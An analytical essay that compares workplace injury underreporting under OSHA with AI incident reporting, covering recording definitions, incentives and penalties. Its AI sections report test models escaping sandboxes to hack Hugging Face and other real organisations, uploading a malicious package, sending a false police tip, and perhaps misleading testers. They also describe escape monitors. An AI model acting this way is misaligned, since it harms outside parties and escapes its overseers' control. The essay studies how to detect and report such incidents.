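Companies also fail to record some cases they already know about. One study covered 16 semiconductor sites whose owners took unusual care over health and safety records. In a sample from the companies' own files, 101 cases met OSHA's recording criteria, but the OSHA logs held only 61 of them.

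Filters also change the mix of cases. The Australian researchers observed that the injuries left after each filter would be "fewer and more severe", so the final figures make the typical injury look worse than it is, as well as undercounting the total. Filters can also remove a larger share of cases over time. American injury rates fell sharply in the 1990s, and Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that insecure jobs and worse access to health care probably caused part of the fall by discouraging workers from reporting.

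### What Washington employers said

In 2011, researchers at Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries visited workplaces that had taken part in the 2008 SOII and interviewed the people who kept the injury records. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, analysed 110 of these interviews. They had already matched the survey against compensation claims, so they knew that 42 workplaces had left out at least one eligible claim and 68 had left out none.

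They checked four rules: whether the record keeper used OSHA's definition of a recordable case, entered cases within seven days, classified their severity correctly, and recorded injuries to temporary workers under the employer's supervision. Only 11 of the 110 followed all four. Thirteen kept no OSHA log, although seven were normally exempt and needed one only for the survey year. Of the 97 that kept a log, about half used their own definition, such as counting every compensation claim or every injury that led to a medical visit. Nineteen classified an injury by whichever lasted longer, the absence or the restricted duties. They would have logged an injury that led to two days at home and ten on light duties as a restricted-duty case, but OSHA's rules make it a case with days away from work.

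Even if 90 percent of employers break the rules, this does not appear to explain the missing injuries, because Wuellner and Bonauto found no association between following any of the four rules and having missing claims. Among workplaces with missing claims, 45 percent used OSHA's definition, compared with 44 percent of those without. Some mistakes lead to too many entries rather than too few. For example, 16 of the 68 complete reporters logged every injury that led to a medical visit, compared with 2 of the 42 under-reporters. How well a company knows the rules is therefore a poor guide to how complete its records are.

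Of the workplaces with missing claims, 71 percent ran more than one shift, compared with 43 percent of the others. Some claims may have been missed because the injuries happened after the record keeper had gone home. Workplaces with missing claims were also more likely to judge supervisors or the record keeper by the injury figures (33 percent against 13 percent). Those that reported every claim more often sent injured workers to a doctor chosen by the employer, which may help the record keeper learn about treatment and time off. To save seven workplaces effort, the Bureau had asked them to report only the injuries from certain dates. All seven left out at least one eligible claim, compared with 35 of the other 103.

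These comparisons don't isolate the effect of each factor. A workplace with many injuries is more likely to run several shifts and to get the instruction about dates, and it also has more chances to miss at least one claim. The response rate was 42 percent, and small employers, builders and workplaces that had reported no lost-time injuries were less likely to take part.

The first study asked about habits, so the same team then asked about individual cases. Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto (2016), in *Employer Reasons for Failing to Report Eligible Workers' Compensation Claims*, matched the 2012 survey against claims and phoned the people who had filled it in. The interviewer described a claim missing from the survey, including the worker's name, and asked whether the injury was on the log, how the company had classified it, and why it had not reached the Bureau. The researchers discussed 171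 claims with 103 workplaces and heard 44 distinct reasons.

The article doesn't report how common each reason was, because its purpose was to find as many reasons as possible. The project's earlier report to the Bureau (Rappin, Wuellner and colleagues, 2014, in *SOII Undercount Research*) gives counts for the main groups.

| Why the claim had no match in the survey | Claims |
|---|---|
| The employer wrongly left the injury off the log | 32 |
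| The injury was on the log, but with a wrong or incomplete entry | 46 |
| The employer made a mistake in the survey itself, or kept no log to copy from | 25 |
| The claim appeared not to belong in the survey, the employer denied that work caused the injury, or the records failed to match | 60 |
| Unknown | 8 |
| Total | 171 |

Employers said they had logged 96 of the 171 missing claims. They had put 64 of those in a milder category than days away from work, and the Bureau collected no individual records for that category. The milder category seemed to be right for 28 of the 64 and wrong for most of the rest. An inspector who checked only whether each injury was on the log would have found no problem with more than half of the 171 claims.

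The 60 claims in the fourth row support the Bureau's objection that matching studies exaggerate underreporting. The linkage had found 1,689 of 2,384 apparently eligible claims in the survey, or 71 percent. If the interviewed employers were typical, and about a third of the unmatched claims did not belong in the survey, the true figure would be nearer 79 percent, or about 77 percent if injuries that employers disputed still count as missing. Fewer than half of the eligible workplaces took part, so this correction is rough.

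Eighteen of the 103 workplaces reported no cases with days away from work in 2012, and nine of these had more than one missing claim. A workplace may report zero cases because it is safe or because it hardly keeps records.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Many employers misunderstood the rules. Washington lets employers hold down their insurance costs by keeping injured workers on full salary, and some record keepers thought that workers who were still paid in full had not lost any workdays. One record keeper believed that the survey covered only sudden injuries and left out a case of carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist. Another reported injuries from only one site when the Bureau had asked about all of the employer's sites.

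Training has limits as a remedy. In the second study, 47 of the 80 people mainly responsible for their company's log had already had formal training, and every one of their workplaces had a claim missing from the survey. Wuellner and Bonauto point out that courses are voluntary and suggest putting clearer instructions on the forms. Wuellner, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Piecing the Puzzle*, propose keeping workplaces in the survey for several years so that the people who fill it in get to know it.

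Other cases were clerical errors or failures of communication. One record keeper left an injury off the log because she confused it with one already entered for a different worker, who had the same surname and was hurt in the same week. Some companies waited for the worker to come back before filling in the days away, so the box was still blank when the survey arrived. One respondent with no log chose "a couple of injuries" from a pile of accident forms. Explaining the definition of an injury would not have prevented these errors, but an electronic form that rejects a blank box or flags two similar entries would have caught some of them.

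In 12 cases the employer knew the rules and the facts but denied that work had caused the injury, even though the state had accepted the claim. Ten of the 12 came from construction companies. The employers said that the worker had reported the injury late, could not point to a particular accident or had a pre-existing condition. OSHA's rules let the employer make this decision, so omitting such a case from the log is not always a violation. Neither training nor better software would change the outcome. Rappin and colleagues suggest requiring employers to accept a doctor's judgement, which would give the decision to someone with less stake in the number of injuries recorded. But the threshold for calling an injury work-related varies between states, so this might make records consistent only within each state.

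Deliberate omission is the hardest cause to find through interviews. None of the 44 reasons the researchers listed is a wish to keep the count down. But the interviewers worked for the agency that runs both the insurance fund and the state's safety enforcement, and 67 workplaces refused to take part. Rappin and colleagues acknowledge that both the refusals and the respondents' discomfort could have hidden wilful underreporting. According to Azaroff and colleagues, in 1987 the National Academy of Sciences found serious and wilful underreporting at several of the largest American corporations. Ten years later OSHA cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager had counted only injuries that led to a hospital stay, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. Stopping deliberate underreporting requires inspections and removing whatever the company gains from a low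 count.

The four causes can look identical in the data. One record keeper said "I just missed it", which could describe an honest mistake or a convenient one. A regulator that finds a missing report should therefore ask how it went missing before deciding whether to make the form clearer or issue a fine.

### The same chain inside an AI company

An AI incident has to pass through the same five steps before a regulator hears of it.

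| Step | Injury at a warehouse | Incident during an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The worker feels the pain | A person or a monitoring program finds the event in the logs |
| Tell the company | The worker tells a supervisor | An engineer, a contractor or the victim tells the staff who handle incidents |
| Classify | The office applies OSHA's definition | Staff apply the definition in each law that covers the company |
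| Record | Someone enters the case in the OSHA log | Someone enters the event in an internal register and preserves the evidence |
| Pass on in time | The employer completes the survey | The company reports to a government office before the deadline |

While noticing a broken wrist is the easiest step in reporting it, noticing is probably the hardest step for an AI incident, because the evidence may be a few lines in a transcript, the stored record of what a model did and wrote during a run. Companies produce enormous numbers of transcripts, and nobody may ever read most of them.

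The clearest example began when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off and had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence had existed for about three months before Anthropic looked for it. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting the search.

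Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of coming across any of the six. Occasional spot checks are unlikely to find events this rare, so a company needs an automated search or a good idea of what to look for.

Anthropic could not rely on the victims either, because the first two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, so an outside body did catch part of the incident. But detecting a malicious package does not by itself reveal that it came from an AI company's test. Anthropic later informed the PyPI team.

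The tests also involved two companies. A contractor called Irregular ran the test environment, Anthropic supplied the model, and neither knew that the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. As with a temporary worker's injury, each company may expect the other to watch for incidents. A reporting law can reduce this risk by making one company responsible for checking each test's logs.

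Anthropic acted quickly once it had noticed the incidents. It identified them on 24 July, notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Most of the delay over the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police in July also came before Anthropic noticed it, in late September. The company told the police a week or two later. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay in detecting the tip as well as the delay in reporting it.

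What a company finds also depends on how it searches. By September Anthropic had widened its review to 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In October the company disclosed the visa applications from May and August, when a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one after the practice form failed to load. These cases involved no break-in, so a search for intrusions could easily miss them.

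Matias and Zhang note that other developers' searches also found old incidents. But searching puts an honest company at a disadvantage, because a company that never looks can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. A law that requires companies to report the incidents they discover therefore also needs to require a search that meets some minimum standard.

Anthropic has since automated part of the work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. For tests inside its own containment software, it found no model that had broken out to reach off-limits outside systems, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. Automated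 monitoring is a sensible remedy for the noticing step, but outsiders can't tell from a clean result how many events the monitors would miss. A company could estimate that by planting known examples in its logs and counting how many the monitors catch.

Some incidents will never appear in a developer's logs. Matias and Zhang point out that developers can see little of what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They recommend extending reporting duties to the other companies in the deployment chain. They also warn that developers train some models in ways that reward the models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. If they are right, reading every transcript would still not reveal every incident.

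The classification of an AI incident is open to the kind of dispute that Washington's builders had with the state. Anthropic judged that the three break-ins by its models were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. It has grounds for this view, because the instructions told the models to attack a target and wrongly said that there was no internet access. But in all four runs against one company, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, and the attack continued. Careful people could disagree about whether an attack during an attack exercise meets the federal guidance's test of "uninstructed actions". Anthropic published the cases anyway, but another developer could reach the same judgement about the cause and conclude that it had nothing to report, just as an employer can attribute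 a worker's bad back to an old injury.

Public bodies have trouble with such declarations too. Every year, California's state agencies must tell the state technology department which "high-risk" automated decision systems they use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they declared none one year and six the next, and that the six included systems the state had failed to report the year before. So at least part of the rise was a correction, not new technology. The totals don't explain the omission. Officials may not have known that a program they used made decisions of the relevant kind, or they may have read "high-risk" narrowly, lost track of a form, or preferred to declare nothing. To find out, someone would have to do what the Washington researchers did and ask the people who completed the first return about each missing system by name.

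## Defining which events must be reported

On 1 January 2002, OSHA changed which injuries US employers had to record. A cut that needed a butterfly bandage (a narrow strip that holds the edges of a wound together) was no longer recordable, because OSHA had reclassified the bandage as first aid. Hospitals had recorded a needle prick only if it led to medical treatment, but now they had to record any prick that might have carried another person's blood. Wiatrowski (2004) describes these changes for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Occupational injury and illness*. Both changed the number of injuries in the log without making work safer or more dangerous.

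### The tests for a recordable injury

OSHA presumes that an injury at the workplace is work-related unless an exception applies. Since 2002 the exceptions have included eating, personal grooming, colds and flu, and car accidents in the company car park during the commute. An existing condition now counts only if work aggravated it significantly, whereas any aggravation used to be enough. An employer who wants to keep a back injury off the log can therefore argue that lifting a box made an already bad back only slightly worse. BLS's *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* explains that the records reflect "the employer's understanding of which cases are work related" as well as the year's injuries.

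Under the treatment test, a work-related injury is recordable if it receives any treatment that isn't on OSHA's list of first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid, for example, but stitches make the injury recordable. Ibuprofen is first aid at over-the-counter strength and medical treatment at prescription strength. A clinic that wants to please an employer can choose the strips or the weaker dose to keep the injury off the log. The same choice may be good medicine, since many small cuts don't need stitches, and only someone who reads the medical notes could tell the difference. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health*, a study by the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed health practitioners and found that some workers also pressed them to downplay injuries.

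Time off or restricted duties make an injury recordable even if the treatment was only first aid. An employer can avoid recording such an injury by persuading the worker to return to normal duties the next morning. If the worker can't manage normal duties, giving them a desk job instead of time off keeps the case on the log but in a milder category. Between 1992 and 2003, according to the Bureau's figures, cases with days away fell by 43.6 percent while cases with only restricted duties or a transfer rose. By 2002, the milder category made up 32 percent of all cases in manufacturing, and cases with days away made up 25 percent. Some employers may have become better at finding light work for injured people, so these figures don't prove manipulation.

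Outsiders can check some of these tests more easily than others. Payroll records show whether someone was absent, and clinic notes show whether someone had stitches, but no record can establish whether lifting a box "significantly" aggravated a bad back. A definition that depends on a word like that leaves the decision to the company, and an auditor who disagrees has no record that proves the company wrong.

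### How much of the fall in injuries came from the rules

Recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell by 35.8 percent between 1992 and 2003, from 6.8 million a year to 4.4 million. Lee Friedman and Linda Forst attributed most of the fall to changes in OSHA's recordkeeping rules, according to Friedman's summary on the public health blog The Pump Handle (Friedman, 2007). Successive Secretaries of Labor had presented the fall as evidence that work was getting safer.

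The study used join-point regression, which fits straight lines to a series and finds the years when the slope changes, without the researcher choosing those years. It found two changes, each at roughly the time the rules changed.

| Period | Yearly change in recorded cases | What OSHA had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | −0.5% | Nothing (the baseline) |
| 1995–2000 | −3.1% | It began to collect employers' records by mail or electronically |
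| 2001–2003 | −8.3% | It introduced new definitions, in force from January 2002 |

Friedman and Forst then extended the baseline trend to 2003, by which recorded cases would have fallen by 407,964. Recorded cases fell by 2.4 million, and the researchers attributed the other 2 million, or 83 percent of the decline, to the rule changes.

Other records support the general idea. Hospital emergency departments treated about 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003, so the number of more acute injuries hardly changed while the employers' count fell steeply. Deaths at work fell only 8.3 percent from 1992 to 2003.

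The 83 percent figure is much weaker. Its baseline is estimated from three years of data, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 3 percent a year to a rise of about 2 percent. If cases were already falling by 3 percent a year, recorded cases would have dropped by nearly 2 million anyway, and the rule changes would explain only about a fifth of the decline. The result also depends on using the number of cases, not the rate per worker. When Friedman and Forst analysed rates, they found a baseline fall of 2.5 percent a year and only one clear change of slope, in 1995. Extending that baseline in the same way would attribute a little under half of the fall in the rate to the rule changes. Friedman and Forst preferred counts because they believed growing employment and incomplete injury records together distorted the rates.

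The dates don't fit perfectly either. Friedman and Forst reasoned that the new definitions already affected the 2001 figures, because employers send in each year's data early in the following year. But employers log injuries as they happen, and Wiatrowski lists the old rule as applying through 2001. The count fell by almost 8 percent that year, when a recession also began. The 1995 change was to how records were collected. Employers who had once had to show their records to visiting officials could now mail them, and Friedman and Forst suggest that employers became less careful once a visit looked unlikely. This may be right, but it would be an effect of enforcement rather than of definitions. Ruser told Paduda (2018) that some sceptics also attribute the decline to tighter limits on which injuries workers' compensation covers, and many employers had been using those limits to decide which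 injuries to enter in their OSHA logs.

Wiatrowski concluded that nobody can determine the exact effect of the 2002 definitions, because no employer recorded the same year under both sets of rules. The effect is clearer in particular industries and groups of workers than in the total. Recorded injuries in hospitals rose from 265,700 in 2001 to 296,100 in 2002, which fits the new rule on needles, while those in restaurants and bars fell from 283,700 to 247,500. Hospitals thus became the industry with the most recorded injuries. Recorded assaults at work rose slightly while overall violent crime fell, possibly because attacks in company car parks had become recordable. Among workers aged 14 and 15, the median absence rose from two days to seven, probably because employers now had to count calendar days and these workers have few shifts a week.

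A legal change can also push a count up. After Türkiye passed a new safety law in 2012, reported injuries immediately rose by 584 per 100,000 workers, according to *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*. The rate rose from 627 in 2012 to 4,316 in 2024, an increase probably too large to be explained by more dangerous work alone.

### The Hugging Face breach under three definitions

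In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach depended on which definition of a reportable incident applied.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

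- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

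A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the third item covers loss of control only when it is "causing death or bodily injury," and nobody was injured. Damage on the scale of the second item was never in question. Only the fourth item can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it requires the models to have deceived OpenAI, not Hugging Face. The exemption for tests might not have helped the company here, since a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the law does not quantify "materially increased," and the developer is the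 first to judge it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

California's law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries deal with what might happen, so a company can write one without mentioning a particular escape. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives a second definition of "critical safety incident" that applies to whistleblowers. It covers all foundation models and includes property damage when someone steals or tampers with model weights. An employee could therefore report an incident that the employer has no duty to report. The state will publish separate summaries of company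 reports and employee reports, which may not cover the same kinds of incidents.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm, but sets a lower threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the other definitions. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company could meet either of the last two conditions, depending on what the intruder read or damaged. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

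The EU's AI Act requires "serious" incidents to be reported, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that it does not make clear how severe an incident must be. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents used a German website as an improvised discussion forum. Independent security researchers later revealed that agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks on RubyGems and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It did not send the AI Office a formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

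Even the basic facts are hard to establish from outside. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the German website in early September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the website incident. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these events.

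The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which fall under a separate article of the Act, shows how much interpretation the definition needs. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* explains that a malfunction may include a wrong classification, downtime or unexpected behaviour. But a violation of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Almost any fault can therefore raise the question of whether the company must report it, and the answer then depends on a judgement about scale.

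*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, US federal guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines incidents by the agent's behaviour rather than by harm. An "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition covers development, testing and use, whether or not outsiders are affected. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

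The Hugging Face breach fits this definition. It would have been a control incident even if the models had only reached the open internet, and a weakness that nearly let them out would probably have been a near miss. But the definition is narrower than the EU's in one respect. If criminals direct an agent to attack a hospital, or hijack it with hidden instructions, it is acting on instructions, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The guidance also leaves a severity scale to future work, so each company must decide which actions are "significant".

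### Narrow and broad definitions

An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final Act adopted California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. High thresholds like these have advantages, since a company can usually tell whether someone died, an official can check, and the few reports that arrive will deserve attention. But they exclude the near misses that come before a disaster.

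In August, OpenAI asked California to lower the threshold, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to define a serious incident as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses. But other events of 2026 suggest that the definition is so close to a description of the Hugging Face breach that it would leave out much else.

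| Event | California's SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | Federal "control incident" | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | No, according to state officials | Yes; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Activity on RubyGems (OpenAI, May) | No injury, so probably not | Disputed; no formal report | Yes, if the researchers are right | Yes, if the researchers are right |
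| Use of a German website as a forum (OpenAI, May) | No injury, so probably not | Unclear; the Commission investigated | Yes | Only if confidential information was at risk |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police (Anthropic, July) | No | Doubtful | Probably; the guidance mentions unauthorised communications | No |

Except where the table mentions an official or a company, these are readings of the wording and not rulings.

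GovAI, a research organisation, argued in September for mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. Investigators learned concrete safety lessons from it, even though California's law did not require anyone to report it. The two earlier events strengthen the argument. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were using outside systems in ways nobody intended, regulators would have had about two months' warning before the breach. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so investigators have more of them to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

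The warning would have depended on OpenAI noticing the events, however, and outside researchers were the ones who revealed the activity on RubyGems.

One of the two stronger objections to covering near misses is the number of reports. If only one in a million of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic reviewed contained something that might have become an incident, a single company would have about 480 events to report from one search. An emergency office with a small staff could not investigate them all, and an important report could sit unread among trivial ones. Companies face the same problem earlier, because, as Sidhu and colleagues warn, people must sort through large numbers of automated alerts. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. So a company can't solve the problem by forwarding whatever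 its monitors flag.

The other objection is that "could have caused harm" is a matter of opinion. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem. Under a vague rule, a cautious company reports hundreds of events and a less cautious one reports none, and both can defend their reading. OSHA's term "significant" aggravation is vague in the same way.

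These objections apply less to a near-miss rule that names observable events. Under OSHA's needle rule, for example, a hospital must record any injury from a needle that might have carried someone else's blood, without estimating the danger of infection or waiting to see whether the worker falls ill. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever an agent reaches a network that its operator had closed off, uses login details that nobody gave it, or changes or submits something on an outside system without permission. A company can usually tell from its logs whether one of these events happened. Based on the published accounts, such a rule would cover the Hugging Face breach and the false police tip. It would not cover an agent that only read a public web page, unless the operator had closed off the internet.

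A list like this has to be revised as it goes out of date. California's law requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine which companies must report, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what they must report.

A list of reportable events also can't anticipate every warning sign. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents, considers how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory thresholds. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining the two. This seems the better choice for AI. Companies would have to report harm and any event on a short list of dangerous ones, and could report anything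 else voluntarily to a body that studies patterns. Regulators should publish the mandatory and voluntary counts separately, because a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that companies are looking harder for incidents.

Any definition must also specify when one event ends and the next begins. Before 2002, OSHA treated an injury that recurred after 30 days as a new case. It dropped the time limit in 2002, and Wiatrowski suggests that this may explain why recorded cases fell among cashiers and shelf stackers, who often have repetitive strain injuries. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents were active outside their limits for months before the Hugging Face breach. A regulator could count this activity as one incident, as one for each outside organisation, or as thousands, one for each agent. The law should specify which of these counts as one incident before reporting begins.

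If California broadens its definition, its count could rise from zero to dozens in a year even if the models behave the same. The state could avoid the problem the Bureau had in 2002 by asking developers to mark, for the first year, which of their reports would also have qualified under the old definition. With only a handful of companies reporting, this would take little work.

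## Removing the rewards for a low count

A company that reports an incident immediately faces lawyers' fees, questions from officials and perhaps the loss of a customer, whereas one that keeps quiet faces consequences only if someone finds out. In the simplest model of this choice, C is the extra cost of reporting, p is the chance that a regulator discovers an unreported incident, and F is the penalty for not reporting it. Not reporting has the lower expected cost when C is greater than p × F.

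California's maximum penalty is $1 million. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the expected penalty (p × F) is $50,000, and a company that cared only about money would hide any incident that cost more than that to report. The table gives this threshold for several penalties and chances of detection.

| Maximum penalty | 1% chance | 5% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,550 (OSHA, ordinary violation, 2025) | $166 | $828 | $4,138 |
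| $1 million (California) | $10,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, repeat violation) | $30,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| $300 million (EU, 3 percent of turnover, for a company with revenue of $10 billion) | $3 million | $15 million | $75 million |

Nobody knows how likely an AI incident is to be detected, and a court may impose less than the maximum penalty. When reporting costs more than the penalty, closer inspection can't remove the financial incentive to hide an incident. A developer that expected a report to cost $5 million would save $4 million by hiding the incident from California, even if it were certain to be caught and had to pay a $1 million penalty.

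### What the model leaves out

Companies disclose more than the model predicts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of break-ins that did not clearly meet California's definition of a reportable incident. The model predicts that they would have stayed silent, because California probably had no penalty for doing so.

Companies also have reason to report an incident because it may come out anyway. Suppose customers and journalists punish concealment, so that exposure costs a company three times as much as an honest report, plus the penalty. If C is the cost of an honest report, F the penalty and p the chance of detection, silence pays only if C is greater than p × (F + 3C). With a $1 million penalty and a 5 percent chance of detection, the reporting cost above which silence pays rises from $50,000 to only about $59,000. With a 25 percent chance, it rises from $250,000 to $1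 million, and if the chance is one in three or more, silence never pays. Reputation therefore deters concealment most when detection is already fairly likely.

Engineers and safety staff may also report incidents because they think it is their duty. A company needs to know what went wrong in order to fix it, but this is only a reason to keep a good internal record. A developer can fix a flaw in its test environment without reporting it to the government.

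The model also treats the company as a single person. OSHA fines the company, but a supervisor who leaves an injury off the log may keep a bonus and pay none of the fine, so even a small reward can outweigh a large fine for that supervisor.

### Inspections, contracts and insurance premiums

OSHA once rewarded low counts. In late 1981, its inspectors began checking a plant's injury records on arrival, and if the log showed a low rate, they left without inspecting the plant. According to an early GAO study of employers' records, inspectors calculated the rate from the employer's own log as the number of injuries with lost or restricted workdays per 100 full-time workers. In fiscal year 1987, OSHA chose about 7,500 plants for inspection from industry rankings based on this rate.

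Some states and industries were outside the policy, so Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, could compare how reported injury rates changed after 1981 with and without it. They used data on 3,059 uninspected plants. In four statistical models, the policy was associated with a fall of 5 to 14 percent in the reported rates of plants it covered. For a plant that would otherwise have logged 20 injuries a year, that is one to three fewer entries. Some of the fall may reflect fewer injuries, since a plant could also earn a short visit by preventing them, but leaving a case off the log is quicker and cheaper.

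An AI regulator would create the same incentive if it investigated only the developers that reported the most incidents. It could avoid this by choosing which developers to investigate partly at random and partly by how capable their models are.

Customers also reward low rates. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (GAO, 2012) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of American manufacturing workplaces. An estimated 31 percent of manufacturers did contract work in 2010, and potential customers had asked about a third of these for their injury rates before signing. Of the manufacturers asked for their rates, 38 percent gave workers prizes for low injury rates, compared with 13 percent of the others. Some of this difference may reflect size, because large manufacturers were more than three times as likely as small ones to offer such prizes. The survey did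 not measure unreported injuries, but it suggests that companies pass customers' demand for low rates on to their workers.

Insurers often base an employer's workers' compensation premium partly on its past injuries. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, describes a study of farms by Rautiainen and colleagues in which premium incentives reduced the rate of claims but not the rate of injuries with 30 or more days of disability. If the incentive had made farms safer, serious injuries should have become rarer too. The pattern fits farmers putting up with small injuries, or paying for them privately, to protect a discount.

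### Prizes and bonuses

GAO estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers had "rate-based" programmes, which reward workers for a low number of reported injuries. Nearly three-quarters of these rewarded workers for reporting none. A typical prize might be a $100 bonus or a free lunch. The pressure not to report is greater when a whole team loses the prize if one member reports an injury, because the injured worker would disappoint everyone else.

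Workers' bonuses depended on low injury rates at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers there had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This shows that a refinery can reward low injury rates while its workers are afraid to mention a much larger danger, though it doesn't show that the bonuses caused the explosion.

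It is hard to measure how many reports the prizes suppress. Pransky and colleagues (1999) were especially interested in incentive programmes when they surveyed industrial plants for *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*. Fewer than 5 percent of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness, although more than 85 percent had work-related symptoms. Some of those symptoms may not have needed a report, and workers gave several reasons for not reporting, so the gap can't be attributed to prizes alone.

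GAO searched for American studies published from 2001 to 2011 and found six on incentive programmes. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. One did not cover rate-based prizes. The other asked nurses in two states how often their colleagues reported injuries, but nurses may not know about injuries that their colleagues hid. Researchers rarely have access to workers' medical records, which would show who was hurt but did not report it. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials whom GAO interviewed believed that rate-based prizes discouraged reporting. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

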